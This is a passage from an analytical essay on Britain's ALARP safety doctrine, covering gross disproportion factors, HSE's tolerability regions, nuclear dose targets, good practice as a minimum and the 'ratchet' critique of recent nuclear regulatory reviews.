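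But this argument works only if the original estimate was a central estimate. HSE asked for "cautious best estimates", and UKOPA wants assumptions that lean toward safety. An analyst who raises the accident frequency to be cautious, then applies a factor of 10 because the frequency is uncertain, counts the same uncertainty twice.

Another reason is that the company that would have to pay for a precaution usually also estimates its cost, and it gains from a high figure. If companies typically claimed twice the true cost, a D of 2 would cancel the exaggeration. Both regulators warn against inflated costs, so they evidently consider the problem real. But a larger factor is a crude remedy, because it penalizes companies that report honestly, and those that exaggerate can exaggerate more. HSE also has a more direct remedy, a database of precaution costs that it commissioned so that its inspectors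 could check companies' estimates.

A third argument is that B adds up small reductions in risk regardless of how they are shared. In the suburb, people living beside the pipe bear almost all the danger, while any money saved by leaving out the slabs goes to the operator and its customers. Someone who would pay £22.64 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would probably want far more than a thousand times that sum to accept a 1 in 100 chance. A value based on small risks will therefore understate what a precaution is worth to people in serious danger. This seems to be the best justification for a factor that rises with the risk to an individual, as Locke's did for the public. It gives little support to a high factor where many people each face a tiny risk.

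Finally, many people consider one accident that kills 100 people worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. HSE's HID circular gave extra weight to hazards that could cause a disaster, such as a major explosion in a built-up area. But the COMAH circular reported that research had questioned explicit mathematical penalties for large accidents, and the circular favored basing decisions on the expected number of deaths. That measure gives the two cases equal weight.

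Disasters have costs beyond the deaths they cause. *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), by the economic consultancy NERA, examines a rival way to value safety. It discusses the recurring problem of how to justify spending much more on some precautions than the expected reduction in human costs would support. Among other things, it suggests looking more closely at public expenditure and other costs. If those costs are real, an analyst can estimate them and include them in B, and D would then need to cover only what nobody could estimate.

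### The objection that the money could save more lives elsewhere

Many economists object that a high factor wastes lives. With a D of 10 and a value of £2.5 million per death prevented, a company may have to spend up to £25 million to prevent one expected death. If another program could prevent a death for £2.5 million, it would prevent ten with the same money. Graham and Vaupel found large disparities in the cost per life saved across agencies and programs. The Treasury's 2005 guidance aims to reduce such disparities by encouraging the government to use consistent values and to spend more on safety in some areas and less where the benefits do not justify the costs. It also acknowledges that health and safety law requires gross disproportion, and states that it does not replace such requirements.

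The objection is strongest when the same body pays for both, as when a government owns a railway and funds hospitals. It can move money from one to the other, so a factor of 10 on the railway may well lead to more deaths overall. If a private pipeline operator saves £125,000 on slabs, the money will go to shareholders or customers, who may spend very little of it on safety.

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, offer a way to extend the objection to private spending. They calculate a cutoff for the cost per life saved, on the view that regulations can increase the risk of death. The usual argument is that people who pay higher prices or earn lower wages have less to spend on their own health and safety. The effect is plausible, but too thinly spread for anyone to trace it to a particular set of slabs. It also supports an upper limit on D more clearly than it supports a D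 of exactly 1, because people would have spent only part of each pound they lose on keeping themselves alive.

A defender of ALARP can add that the operator, unlike the hospital, created the danger. Someone who exposes the neighbors to an explosion owes them protection, even if a stranger elsewhere could be saved more cheaply. That is a moral claim about responsibility, which a comparison of costs per life saved can neither prove nor refute. But it doesn't explain why the multiple should be 10 rather than 3. Uncertainty and exaggerated costs can justify a factor of a few, at least when the estimates were not already cautious. A factor of 10 also needs the argument about people in serious danger, so anyone who wants to use it should first show that someone is in such danger.

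British ministers are now reconsidering the test for the nuclear industry. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group commissioned by the government, complained that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet", requiring ever-lower risks even when the benefits are negligible, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. It recommended asking what is proportionate to the level of risk instead of what is grossly disproportionate. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the recommendation to matter well beyond the nuclear industry, although his law firm has a stake in it, having proposed a nearly identical test to the taskforce.

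The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle but chose a milder change. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers while maintaining the current level of protection, and it aimed to finish by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that other parts of the reform were behind schedule by September 30, including some definitions of risk that were more than 90 days late. The number used in any such definition would matter a great deal. If the same definition applied to pipelines and fixed D at 3, for example, the operator in the suburb could leave out the slabs.

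## The intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions

In HSE's circulars, the disproportion factor rose from about 1 for the smallest risks to 10 or more for the largest. To apply this scale, an inspector has to know which risks count as small and which as large, so HSE divides risks into three regions. HSE rules out risks in the intolerable region whatever the activity's benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. A duty-holder may run a risk in the tolerable region only after reducing it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risks in the broadly acceptable region are so low that HSE does not normally press for further reduction.

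The intolerable region appears to be an absolute bar within ALARP, but that depends on where the limit lies and what regulators do when a risk exceeds it.

### From Sizewell B to a general framework

The framework began with the Sizewell B inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. He wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, and thought people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), this was a new attitude. People had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, many of whom thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public.

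HSE published the first version of that document in February 1988. A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, examined it closely, and HSE revised it in 1992. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) then extended the framework to every industry HSE regulates. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but in June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

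HSE distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones in 1992. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it further when possible, whereas they accept a risk when they are prepared to take it pretty well as it is.

In 2001 HSE described the framework as a combination of three simpler approaches, each of which it judged inadequate. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. The second compares costs and benefits but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. The third requires state-of-the-art controls everywhere, so a furniture factory would have to be as clean as a factory making medicines. HSE's framework relies mainly on rights in the intolerable region and mainly on costs and benefits in the other two, with technical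 standards supporting both.

The regions come from regulatory policy, not from the law that imposes the ALARP duty. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) states that the law does not require a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable, and that the duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions. An employer therefore does not break the 1974 Act just because its risks are intolerable, but it will find it hard to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

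### Where the numbers come from

HSE expresses the limits as a yearly chance of death. The 2001 document contains all the main figures, but HSE gave many of its reasons in 1992.

For workers, the upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. HSE chose it because this was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more.

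For members of the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Workers know about the risks of their jobs and have some choice about taking them, while people who live near a plant cannot choose, and some are especially vulnerable. These are good reasons for a stricter limit, but they don't show that it should be ten times stricter. HSE added that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

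The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million for both groups. In 1992 HSE compared this to the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not make people change their ordinary behavior. In 2001 HSE compared it with the chance of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It also argued that activities with such low risks often save lives. Electricity kills a few people each year but also powers lights, heating and life-support machines. This is a good argument for electricity, but it would not justify the same risk from something useless.

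Most of these figures describe risks that people already put up with, which gives the figures some basis in experience. But divers may accept a dangerous job because they have no better one, so their acceptance does not show that the risk is reasonable. HSE calls the figures guidelines to be interpreted "with commonsense".

A limit based on the most dangerous ordinary jobs will also seldom affect other workers, and HSE acknowledges that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction. But these are averages for whole industries, so some groups of workers may have faced a risk above 1 in 1,000.

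### Individual risk and the most exposed person

Individual risk is the yearly chance of harm to one person. An average across a population can hide it. HSE gave the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of death would be meaningless because most people never hang-glide.

The same problem arises within a workplace. Suppose a plant employs 100 people. Ten of them do work that has a 1 in 500 chance of killing them each year, and the other 90 sit in an office at almost no risk. The average risk is 1 in 5,000, well within the limit, even though ten people face twice the tolerable level. Hiring another 100 office workers would lower the average to 1 in 10,000 without making anyone safer. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to use it as a standard of tolerability because the average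 depends on which workers are counted.

Regulators therefore assess a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, often the person most exposed to it. For a nuclear site, HSE described three such people:

- a child who is always in the nearest house;
- someone who regularly eats as much as is plausible of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges;
- someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather.

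Perhaps nobody lives exactly like this, so the method will tend to overstate the risk to real neighbors. But it takes much less work than assessing everyone, and it can be used before anyone is exposed. If only actual people counted, an employer could also keep each worker's risk low by regularly replacing workers, without reducing the hazard. When a real person is more vulnerable than the hypothetical one, HSE expects the duty-holder to adapt the precautions.

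### Societal risk

Societal risk is the chance of an event that harms many people at once. Analysts plot how often accidents might kill at least a given number of people. In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site beside a housing estate. HSE warned that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

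The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After safety improvements and a discussion in Parliament, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion is therefore a precedent from one existing site, where closure would have been costly, rather than a calculation of what society should accept. HSE's 1992 document also gave the same frequency, about 1 in 5,000, for an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties, while the other document refers to 50 deaths. Casualties can include injured people, but that alone does not explain how HSE arrived at 50 deaths.

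HSE's circular for chemical sites extended the criterion to accidents of other sizes by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident killing 500 or more people would then be intolerable if its frequency exceeded 1 in 50,000 a year. ONR uses a different threshold for nuclear accidents, based on 100 or more immediate or eventual deaths.

Neither kind of limit fully covers a hazard that kills many people one at a time. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. That is below the broadly acceptable level, but in a population of about 57 million it meant about 38 deaths a year. The 50-death criterion would not cover these deaths either, because they happened in separate incidents. HSE still took action, partly because some landlords were skipping simple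 safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk. It could do so because it also considers "societal concerns", a broader category that includes unfairness and harm to vulnerable groups. A similarly small individual risk would cause many more deaths in a product used as widely as ChatGPT. If 500 million users each faced a 1 in a million chance of death per year, about 500 would die annually.

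### How absolute the upper limit is

The law sets some upper limits. Current radiation regulations limit a worker's dose to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year and a member of the public's to 1 mSv. For comparison, people in Britain receive about 2.7 mSv a year on average, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A duty-holder that exceeds a legal limit cannot argue that compliance would have cost too much. ONR's guide to ALARP contrasts fixed dose limits like these with duties that depend on what is reasonable.

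The legal limit and the tolerable limit have not always matched. When HSE revised its document in 1992, the law still allowed workers 50 mSv a year. HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert, so a worker at the legal limit faced a risk of 1 in 400. That was two and a half times what the same document called just tolerable. (New official guidance had already reduced the dose in effect to 20 mSv, pending a change in the regulations.)

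Most upper limits are only policy, and regulators sometimes allow a site to operate above them. ONR may permit this if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. The operator must also have a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. ONR will consider shutting the facility down, but this would not remove the risk at some sites, such as a store of dangerous material, because the material would still be there. The choice at such a site is between slower and faster ways of making it safe.

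For chemical sites, HSE's withdrawn circular required action on intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost", which it expressed as a very high or infinite disproportion factor. Only an infinite factor would make the requirement absolute. With a factor of 1,000, an operator could still leave out a precaution that cost 2,000 times the benefit. The word "almost" suggests a very high factor, not an infinite one, though the circular also said that cost-benefit analysis does not apply in this region. The circular was much weaker on societal risk. Where a risk was excessive only because of the number of people who might die together, HSE's policy at the time was to ask sites to adopt cheaper measures voluntarily rather than to enforce reductions.

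Outright bans are rare. A 1967 regulation prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain because it turns directly from a solid into a vapor. The law also bans certain lead glazes in pottery and bars people under 18 from some work with lead. HSE explained that the bans on 2-naphthylamine and the glazes were still in force because good alternatives existed and controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort. So even these bans rest partly on comparing the burden of a ban with the burden of controlling the risk. If the glazes had been irreplaceable, the case for banning them would have been weaker.

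HSE also allows exceptions for good reasons, such as when rescue workers briefly face an intolerable risk to save lives, or when workers remove asbestos before a building is demolished. The upper limit is therefore a strong presumption against running a risk, and is absolute only where the law sets a number or prohibits the activity. Large profits or many satisfied customers aren't enough to overcome the presumption. A duty-holder must show something closer to necessity, for example that stopping the activity would leave people in as much danger as before.

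### Whether the duty continues below the lower limit

The legal duty to reduce risk applies however low the risk already is, but HSE's statements have been less consistent. In 1992 it said that the regulator need not ask for improvements in the broadly acceptable region, provided that employers would actually keep the risk that low. In 2001 it said it would not usually require further action "unless reasonably practicable measures are available", but that exception covers everything the law requires. The circular for chemical sites departed furthest from the legal duty. It assumed that sites following good practice need do nothing more, and expressed this as a disproportion factor of zero. Taken literally, a factor of zero would excuse even the cheapest precaution, yet the circular also told sites to consider obvious, cheap measures.

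The practical difference is often small, because there is little risk left to remove. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in a million chance of death a year. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, removing the whole risk would be worth £2,264 a year. With a disproportion factor of 2, the duty-holder could leave out any precaution that cost more than about £4,500 a year, but would still have to fit a £500 alarm that eliminated the risk. If a million people faced the same risk, removing it would be worth £2.26 million a year, so the duty could still require expensive precautions.

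### The dose target of 0.02 millisieverts

ONR turns the regions into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective. For members of the public, the lower figure for normal operation is a dose of 0.02 mSv a year. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the final report of the taskforce that criticized ALARP as a ratchet, explains how ONR derived this figure.

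The calculation begins with the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. It then assumes that radiation adds a 5 percent risk of death for each sievert (1,000 mSv), and that this relationship holds in a straight line down to the smallest doses. The dose that produces a risk of 1 in a million is therefore

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv

The same arithmetic converts the other limits into doses, which can be compared with the figures regulators actually use.

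| Limit | Yearly risk of death | Dose giving that risk | Dose figure in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 20 mSv | 20 mSv (law) |
| Upper limit, public | 1 in 10,000 | 2 mSv | 1 mSv (law) |
| Broadly acceptable, radiation workers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 mSv | 1 mSv (ONR policy) |
| Broadly acceptable, public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 mSv | 0.02 mSv (ONR policy) |

ONR has not treated a risk of 1 in a million as binding everywhere. Only the lower target for the public follows strictly from that figure. The target for radiation workers is 50 times higher and corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000.

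Fingleton objects that 0.02 mSv is far too low. It is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives in a year, and one transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times as much. International and British health bodies recommend planning for no more than 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and operators in Canada and Japan typically use between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv. The straight-line assumption is also very uncertain at such small doses. ONR's dose targets were lowered in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because radiation was found to be more dangerous. According to the Review, the targets add substantially to the cost of designing, building, running and dismantling nuclear plants, with no meaningful health benefit.

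The comparison with ordinary exposure is inconclusive. On the straight-line assumption, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above HSE's upper limit for the public. HSE would therefore consider the extra risk intolerable if a power station gave its neighbors as much radiation as they already receive. This could mean either that the assumption exaggerates the risk from small doses or that people are entitled to stricter protection from a company than from nature. The comparison with other countries is stronger evidence, because their operators also impose the risk on neighbors who did not choose it.

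ONR says the target only marks where its inspectors generally stop pressing for improvements. It calls this a pragmatic use of its resources and "not a green light" for operators to stop considering ALARP.

Fingleton replies that ONR also describes these figures as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that operators and inspectors treat them as real targets. This seems plausible even if every inspector follows the policy correctly. An operator may have to defend its decisions at length if it is above 0.02 mSv, but can usually expect to be left alone if it is below. A company that wants a quick approval will therefore design for 0.02 mSv even if nobody orders it to.

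The published evidence that this happens is thinner. One of the Review's examples is a reactor design that gained expensive air filters during ONR's assessment, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the 1 mSv limit for the public, the filters lowered a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million, which is worth about a penny a year at the value HSE places on preventing a death. The ALARP test is unlikely to have required them unless a huge number of people were exposed. The case shows a company doing more than the law required, but not that the 0.02 mSv target was the reason. The Review also doesn't cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly to let people speak openly, so outsiders can't check how common such cases are.

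*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, makes the same complaint about industries beyond nuclear power that base their criteria on HSE's 2001 document.

Fingleton wants the UK government to define what is tolerable, and to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it would convene an independent expert panel to review how the nuclear industry interprets the framework. The panel was due to report by June, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. ONR could raise the 0.02 mSv target without a change in the law because the target is only policy, but raising the 1 mSv limit would require new regulations.

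## Good practice as a minimum, and the presumption against relaxing controls

HSE decides the great majority of ALARP cases by checking whether the duty-holder has adopted relevant good practice, meaning the precautions HSE already recognizes as the proper way to control that hazard. Most ALARP decisions therefore involve no ratio or risk estimate. For example, a factory owner who needs to guard a conveyor belt can look up the standard for conveyor guards and follow it.

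Good practice is an ALARP judgment that someone has already made. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says that HSE recognizes a practice only if it takes account of the risk, the sacrifice and what is technically feasible. The practice must also rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment, so an instruction to keep hands clear of a moving belt isn't enough if a guard would work. A duty-holder who follows a practice that fully covers the hazard doesn't have to repeat the calculation, but must show that the practice is relevant and up to date.

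"Good practice" here means practice good enough to satisfy the law. ONR distinguishes it from "best" practice, which goes further than the law requires and which its inspectors should not normally consider.

### A minimum that calculations cannot undercut

HSE's 2001 framework made good practice the minimum "irrespective of situation based risk estimates", and HSE later repeated this passage to its chemical inspectors. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis add that a calculation cannot be "used to undermine existing standards and good practice".

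Treating good practice as a minimum can change the result in the café example. Suppose a recognized standard requires a handrail on cellar stairs, but the owner rarely uses the cellar and estimates that a £300 rail would prevent only £15 worth of falls. The cost is 20 times the benefit, so even a disproportion factor of 10 would let the owner leave the rail out. HSE would still expect it. One reason to prefer the standard is that it can draw on experience of thousands of staircases, while the owner is guessing about an accident that has never happened there. The drawback is that some owners will fit rails that are hardly worth having.

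Good practice sets the minimum level of protection, but HSE accepts a different approach if the resulting risks are no greater than they would be under good practice. ONR points out that good practice is a regulatory policy with no basis in legislation, so nobody has a legal duty to follow it as such. Approved Codes of Practice come closest to binding rules. If a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will convict unless the employer shows that it complied with the law another way.

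Following good practice may also not be enough. HSE warned in its circular on hazardous installations that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. A chemical plant could therefore follow all of this guidance and still have to do more to protect people nearby.

### Who decides, and what happens when a technology is new

Regulators decide what counts as good practice, but the courts ultimately decide whether a duty-holder did enough. Besides its own codes and guidance, HSE may recognize standards from other government departments, standards bodies, trade federations and professional institutions. It may also recognize an unwritten custom if it is well defined and meets the same conditions as a written standard. An industry can therefore help set its own good practice, but a practice does not qualify just because every company follows it.

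A new technology may have no good practice to follow. The duty to reduce risk still applies, but the duty-holder can't meet it by pointing to established practice, and so has more to prove. British spaceflight guidance, *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, tells applicants to implement appropriate standards "where they exist" and to consider further measures as well. HSE sees more use for cost-benefit analysis in such cases, but the analysis needs accident frequencies, which are seldom known for a new technology. In a circular, HSE told duty-holders to implement any measure that looked reasonable at first sight if the situation was very uncertain or the worst accident could harm many people.

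### The presumption against relaxing a control

The same circular dealt briefly with going backwards. Relaxing a control, HSE wrote, "will be exceptional", and it gave two examples. New evidence might show that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or the number of people at risk might fall significantly. HSE has withdrawn the circular, but its guidance on good practice remains on its website and points the same way, since HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide. (For an AI developer, the standard not to be relaxed might be the behavior of the previous model.)

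In both examples the risk has shrunk, so the ordinary ALARP test would give the same answer. Suppose a filter costs £50,000 a year and prevents £20,000 worth of harm, a ratio of 2.5. If the substance turns out to be 20 times less harmful, the filter prevents only £1,000 worth of harm and the ratio rises to 50. The ratio also rises to 50 if the number of people nearby falls from 200 to 10. The company can then argue that the filter's cost is grossly disproportionate.

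The presumption matters more when the risk has not changed. A company might calculate that an existing control costs 15 times what it is worth, and ask to remove it. This is "reverse ALARP", the use of cost-benefit analysis to justify lowering an existing safety standard. HSE's research report *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* rejects it as a pitfall.

Fitting a control and keeping it usually have different costs. This partly explains the apparent inconsistency of excusing one company from fitting a control that costs 15 times its benefit, while requiring another company with the same risk to keep it. In UKOPA's pipeline example, the whole cost of the protective slabs was in laying them, so the operator would save nothing by digging them up. A fair calculation would count only the cost of keeping a control, which is small for most physical safeguards.

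That argument doesn't work for controls that cost money every year, such as patrols or inspections. The better argument for these is that the accidents a working control prevents don't appear in any record, so a company can mistake its good record for proof that the control is unnecessary. The company also has an incentive to underestimate the control's benefit. These are reasons to demand strong evidence before removing a control, but they don't justify keeping it forever.

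Australia's rail regulator allows more exceptions. ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) has a section on "Reverse SFAIRP", which accepts that an operator may remove a control on "very specific, albeit limited, occasions". These include cases where

- the cost of maintaining the control has risen substantially;
- other controls now do most of its work;
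- it interferes with another control;
- the operator can show that the law never required it.

ONRSR wants a comprehensive risk assessment before an operator removes a control. It also rejects cost-cutting removals if the operator has not considered whether the control is still reasonably practicable. The last item on the list comes close to reverse ALARP, because an operator could try to prove it with the same calculation that HSE rejects in its report. ONRSR is interpreting an Australian statute, so its list is not evidence of British law. But the list fits the logic of gross disproportion better than a near-total refusal to allow removals would, because the duty never included controls that were not reasonably practicable.

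### Old plant and the duty to keep reviewing

Regulators are more lenient when an old plant has never had a modern control. HSE expects the owner to compare the plant with current good practice and adopt whatever is reasonably practicable, which may be only part of it.

ONRSR gives the example of an interlock that stops a train from moving while a door is open. New passenger trains typically have one, and older trains may not. Suppose an interlock prevents £5,000 worth of harm over a train's life and costs £4,000 to build into a new train, but £60,000 to add to an old one. The ratios of cost to harm prevented are 0.8 and 12. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must have the interlock on new trains and may run old ones without it. Two trains on the same line may therefore lawfully offer different protection from the same hazard. But an operator that already has an interlock would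 save only its upkeep by disconnecting it, and would find that very hard to justify.

This leniency is not permanent, because duty-holders must keep reviewing their controls as knowledge and technology improve. When a standard rises, HSE expects the owner of an existing plant to upgrade if it is reasonably practicable. ONRSR accepts a case against upgrading that rests largely on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed. Otherwise the operator has to assume a typical extension of that life, which stops it from postponing an upgrade year after year.

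### A redesign that lowers the total risk

The presumption is harder to apply when a change makes a system safer overall but weakens one of its safeguards. Suppose the operator of the pipeline in the suburb already runs the extra patrols, which leave a risk of about 0.000177 casualties a year. It now wants to lay slabs and cancel the patrols. The risk would fall by more than half, to 0.0000768, but the pipeline would lose an existing safeguard.

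British guidance does not fully support either protecting every safeguard separately, which would require the operator to keep the patrols, or judging only the total risk, which would let the operator cancel them without further argument. ONR expects duty-holders to consider the overall risk of a site, including any new risks that a safety measure creates. But HSE's circular required every reasonably practicable measure, or combination of measures, and did not allow duty-holders to choose a less protective option just because it was significantly cheaper.

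The operator therefore has to compare the slabs alone with the slabs and patrols together, as well as with the old arrangement. With the slabs in place, the ratio for the patrols is about 23, as before, so the operator may cancel them if the limit is 10. If the patrols cost £700 a year instead of £2,700, the ratio would be about 6 and the operator would have to keep them, even though the total risk with the slabs alone would be lower than under the old arrangement.

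It also matters who bears the risk. Suppose the company in the earlier example moves its chemical from one tank into drums. Expected deaths among neighbors fall from 0.004 to 0.001 a year, while those among the workers who change the drums rise from 0.001 to 0.002. The total falls from 0.005 to 0.003, but HSE told inspectors to consider workers and the public separately where appropriate. The company would still have to give the workers any reasonably practicable protection. If one worker bore all of the workers' risk, that person would face a 1 in 500 chance of death each year, which is above HSE's upper limit.

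ONRSR goes further and does not let an operator take resources from people at low risk to protect people at higher risk, even though someone trying to save the most lives with a fixed budget would do so. ONRSR reasons that the law requires every risk to be minimized so far as is reasonably practicable, and a bigger risk elsewhere does not excuse neglecting a smaller one.

When there are several duty-holders, nobody may be responsible for the total risk. Each organization has to reduce only the risks it controls, so one organization's precautions can increase another's risks. Fingleton gives the example of a dockyard where a delay in safety improvements could affect safe operations at sea.

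Even for a single duty-holder, a claim that total risk has fallen may be hard to verify. If accident frequencies are uncertain by a factor of ten and the two designs could fail in quite different ways, an estimated halving of the risk is weak evidence of a real fall, because the errors in the two estimates will not cancel out. Where an accident could have serious consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. A duty-holder that replaces a physical barrier with something less tangible can therefore expect more resistance than its estimate of total risk would suggest.

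### The ratchet objection

If good practice is a minimum and controls are hard to remove, standards can rise easily but will seldom fall. In the nuclear industry, according to Fingleton, the latest plant and its safety documents influence what regulators regard as good practice. Designers then treat that practice as mandatory because they think this is the easiest way to get approval. The next plant starts from the higher level, so standards rise "with no clear link to an increase in risk".

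Both reactor examples in Fingleton's Review concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives discussed included dual lifting systems, major changes to the building, and a ramp that needed a 230-meter structure. According to the Review, these were grossly disproportionate, and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a dispute that took significant time and money.

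The other case is the air filters described earlier, which the company added to the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and fuel-handling area. They are worth perhaps a penny a year to a neighbor. Fingleton uses them to show that companies often add a control because they expect it to take less effort than arguing with the regulator.

A defender of the doctrine can reply that the lift limit was a misuse of good practice. ONR's own guide requires a practice to be relevant to the circumstances, and a limit from a different kind of reactor arguably was not. The doctrine also eventually gave the right answer, since the original design survived. Companies can also resist successfully. Fingleton reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility. For repeated designs, ONR generally lets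 an earlier plant serve as a template without reopening old arguments, if the risks are low and not too much time has passed.

Rising standards are also partly intentional. If a control costs 20 times what it is worth and its price then falls by three quarters, the ratio drops to 5 and the control may become compulsory, although the risk has not changed. A higher standard can therefore be justified even without a link to increased risk. To show that it was unjustified, Fingleton would need to show that the cost was still grossly disproportionate, which seems likely for the filters.

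But this reply does not fully answer the objection. ONR says that best practice goes beyond what the law requires, while HSE suggests that designers of new plant compare their work with the safety achieved in "best practice" designs. A cautious company will find it hard to tell this suggestion from a requirement. And if a regulator mistakenly recognizes an extravagant control as good practice, the mistake is difficult to correct, because cost-benefit analysis may not be used to undermine good practice.

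The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* sets out ten principles that government, industry and regulators have since agreed for applying ALARP more proportionately within existing legal duties. More open discussion between companies and regulators might have ended the dispute over the lift limit sooner. It would help less with the filters unless the company had a reason to object, because neither side was asking to leave them out.

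## Is the test too vague?

In the dispute over the reactor's fuel pool, the designer and some of ONR's inspectors applied the same legal test to the same building but disagreed about what it required. Critics blame the wording, arguing that "reasonably practicable" and "grossly disproportionate" are too vague to tell a company what it has to do. They are making several complaints at once, and a clearer definition would answer only some of them.

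### What the critics object to

One complaint is that no court has said how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. The UK government accepts that no legislation defines the term either. Industries have developed their own rules of thumb. According to Fingleton, people on nuclear sites take the test to mean a factor of 10 at the Basic Safety Level and a factor of 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. A factor of 1 means equal weighing, so the rule of thumb does not require gross disproportion at the Basic Safety Objective.

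The lack of a fixed threshold for gross disproportion matters only for some decisions. Suppose one inspector thinks a cost is gross once it reaches twice the benefit, and another waits until it reaches ten times. They will agree about every precaution with a cost-to-benefit ratio below 2 or above 10. In UKOPA's pipeline example, they would disagree about both precautions in the suburb, where the ratios were 3.4 and 4.1. In the countryside, where the ratios were 10.1 and 24.9, both inspectors would let the operator leave the precautions out.

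Critics also complain that judgments vary from one inspector or company to another. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* describes different inspectors assessing the same installation at different times and reaching different conclusions. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce published its final report, many stakeholders asked it to resolve how companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". This evidence is mostly testimony, some of it from companies that would gain from a looser test. It does not show how often inspectors disagree.

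Some of the trouble may also come from a shortage of inspectors, which a better definition would not fix. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* links a rigid, defensive style of regulation to a shortage of staff, especially senior inspectors. The union Prospect told Parliament that funding cuts had left its inspector members in "fire-fighting mode", with no capacity to develop advisory services.

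Another objection is that the party that pays for a precaution also makes the first calculation. Under Lord Justice Asquith's formula in *Edwards*, that party is the owner, who can avoid paying by assuming that accidents are rare and precautions expensive. Jackson similarly objects to letting AI companies decide alone whether their models are safe enough. But this is a problem of incentives more than of vagueness, and owners could still skew their estimates if the factor were fixed. If the law set it at 10, an owner whose honest estimates gave a ratio of 7 could reach 10.5 by overstating the cost by half.

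Finally, a company may learn only after an accident whether it complied. According to the Hazards Forum, regulators sometimes respond to requests for clarity by saying that the matter is for the courts. Fingleton similarly complains that regulators are often happy to say "not good enough" but unwilling to say what would be good enough.

The complaint about timing is partly overstated. An employer breaks the 1974 Act by exposing people to a risk, so a prosecutor can bring a case without waiting for an accident. An inspector can also serve an improvement notice, which orders a change by a set date, and the employer can appeal to a tribunal before anyone is hurt. But a company that hears nothing from its inspector can't be sure that a court would later agree with its decisions.

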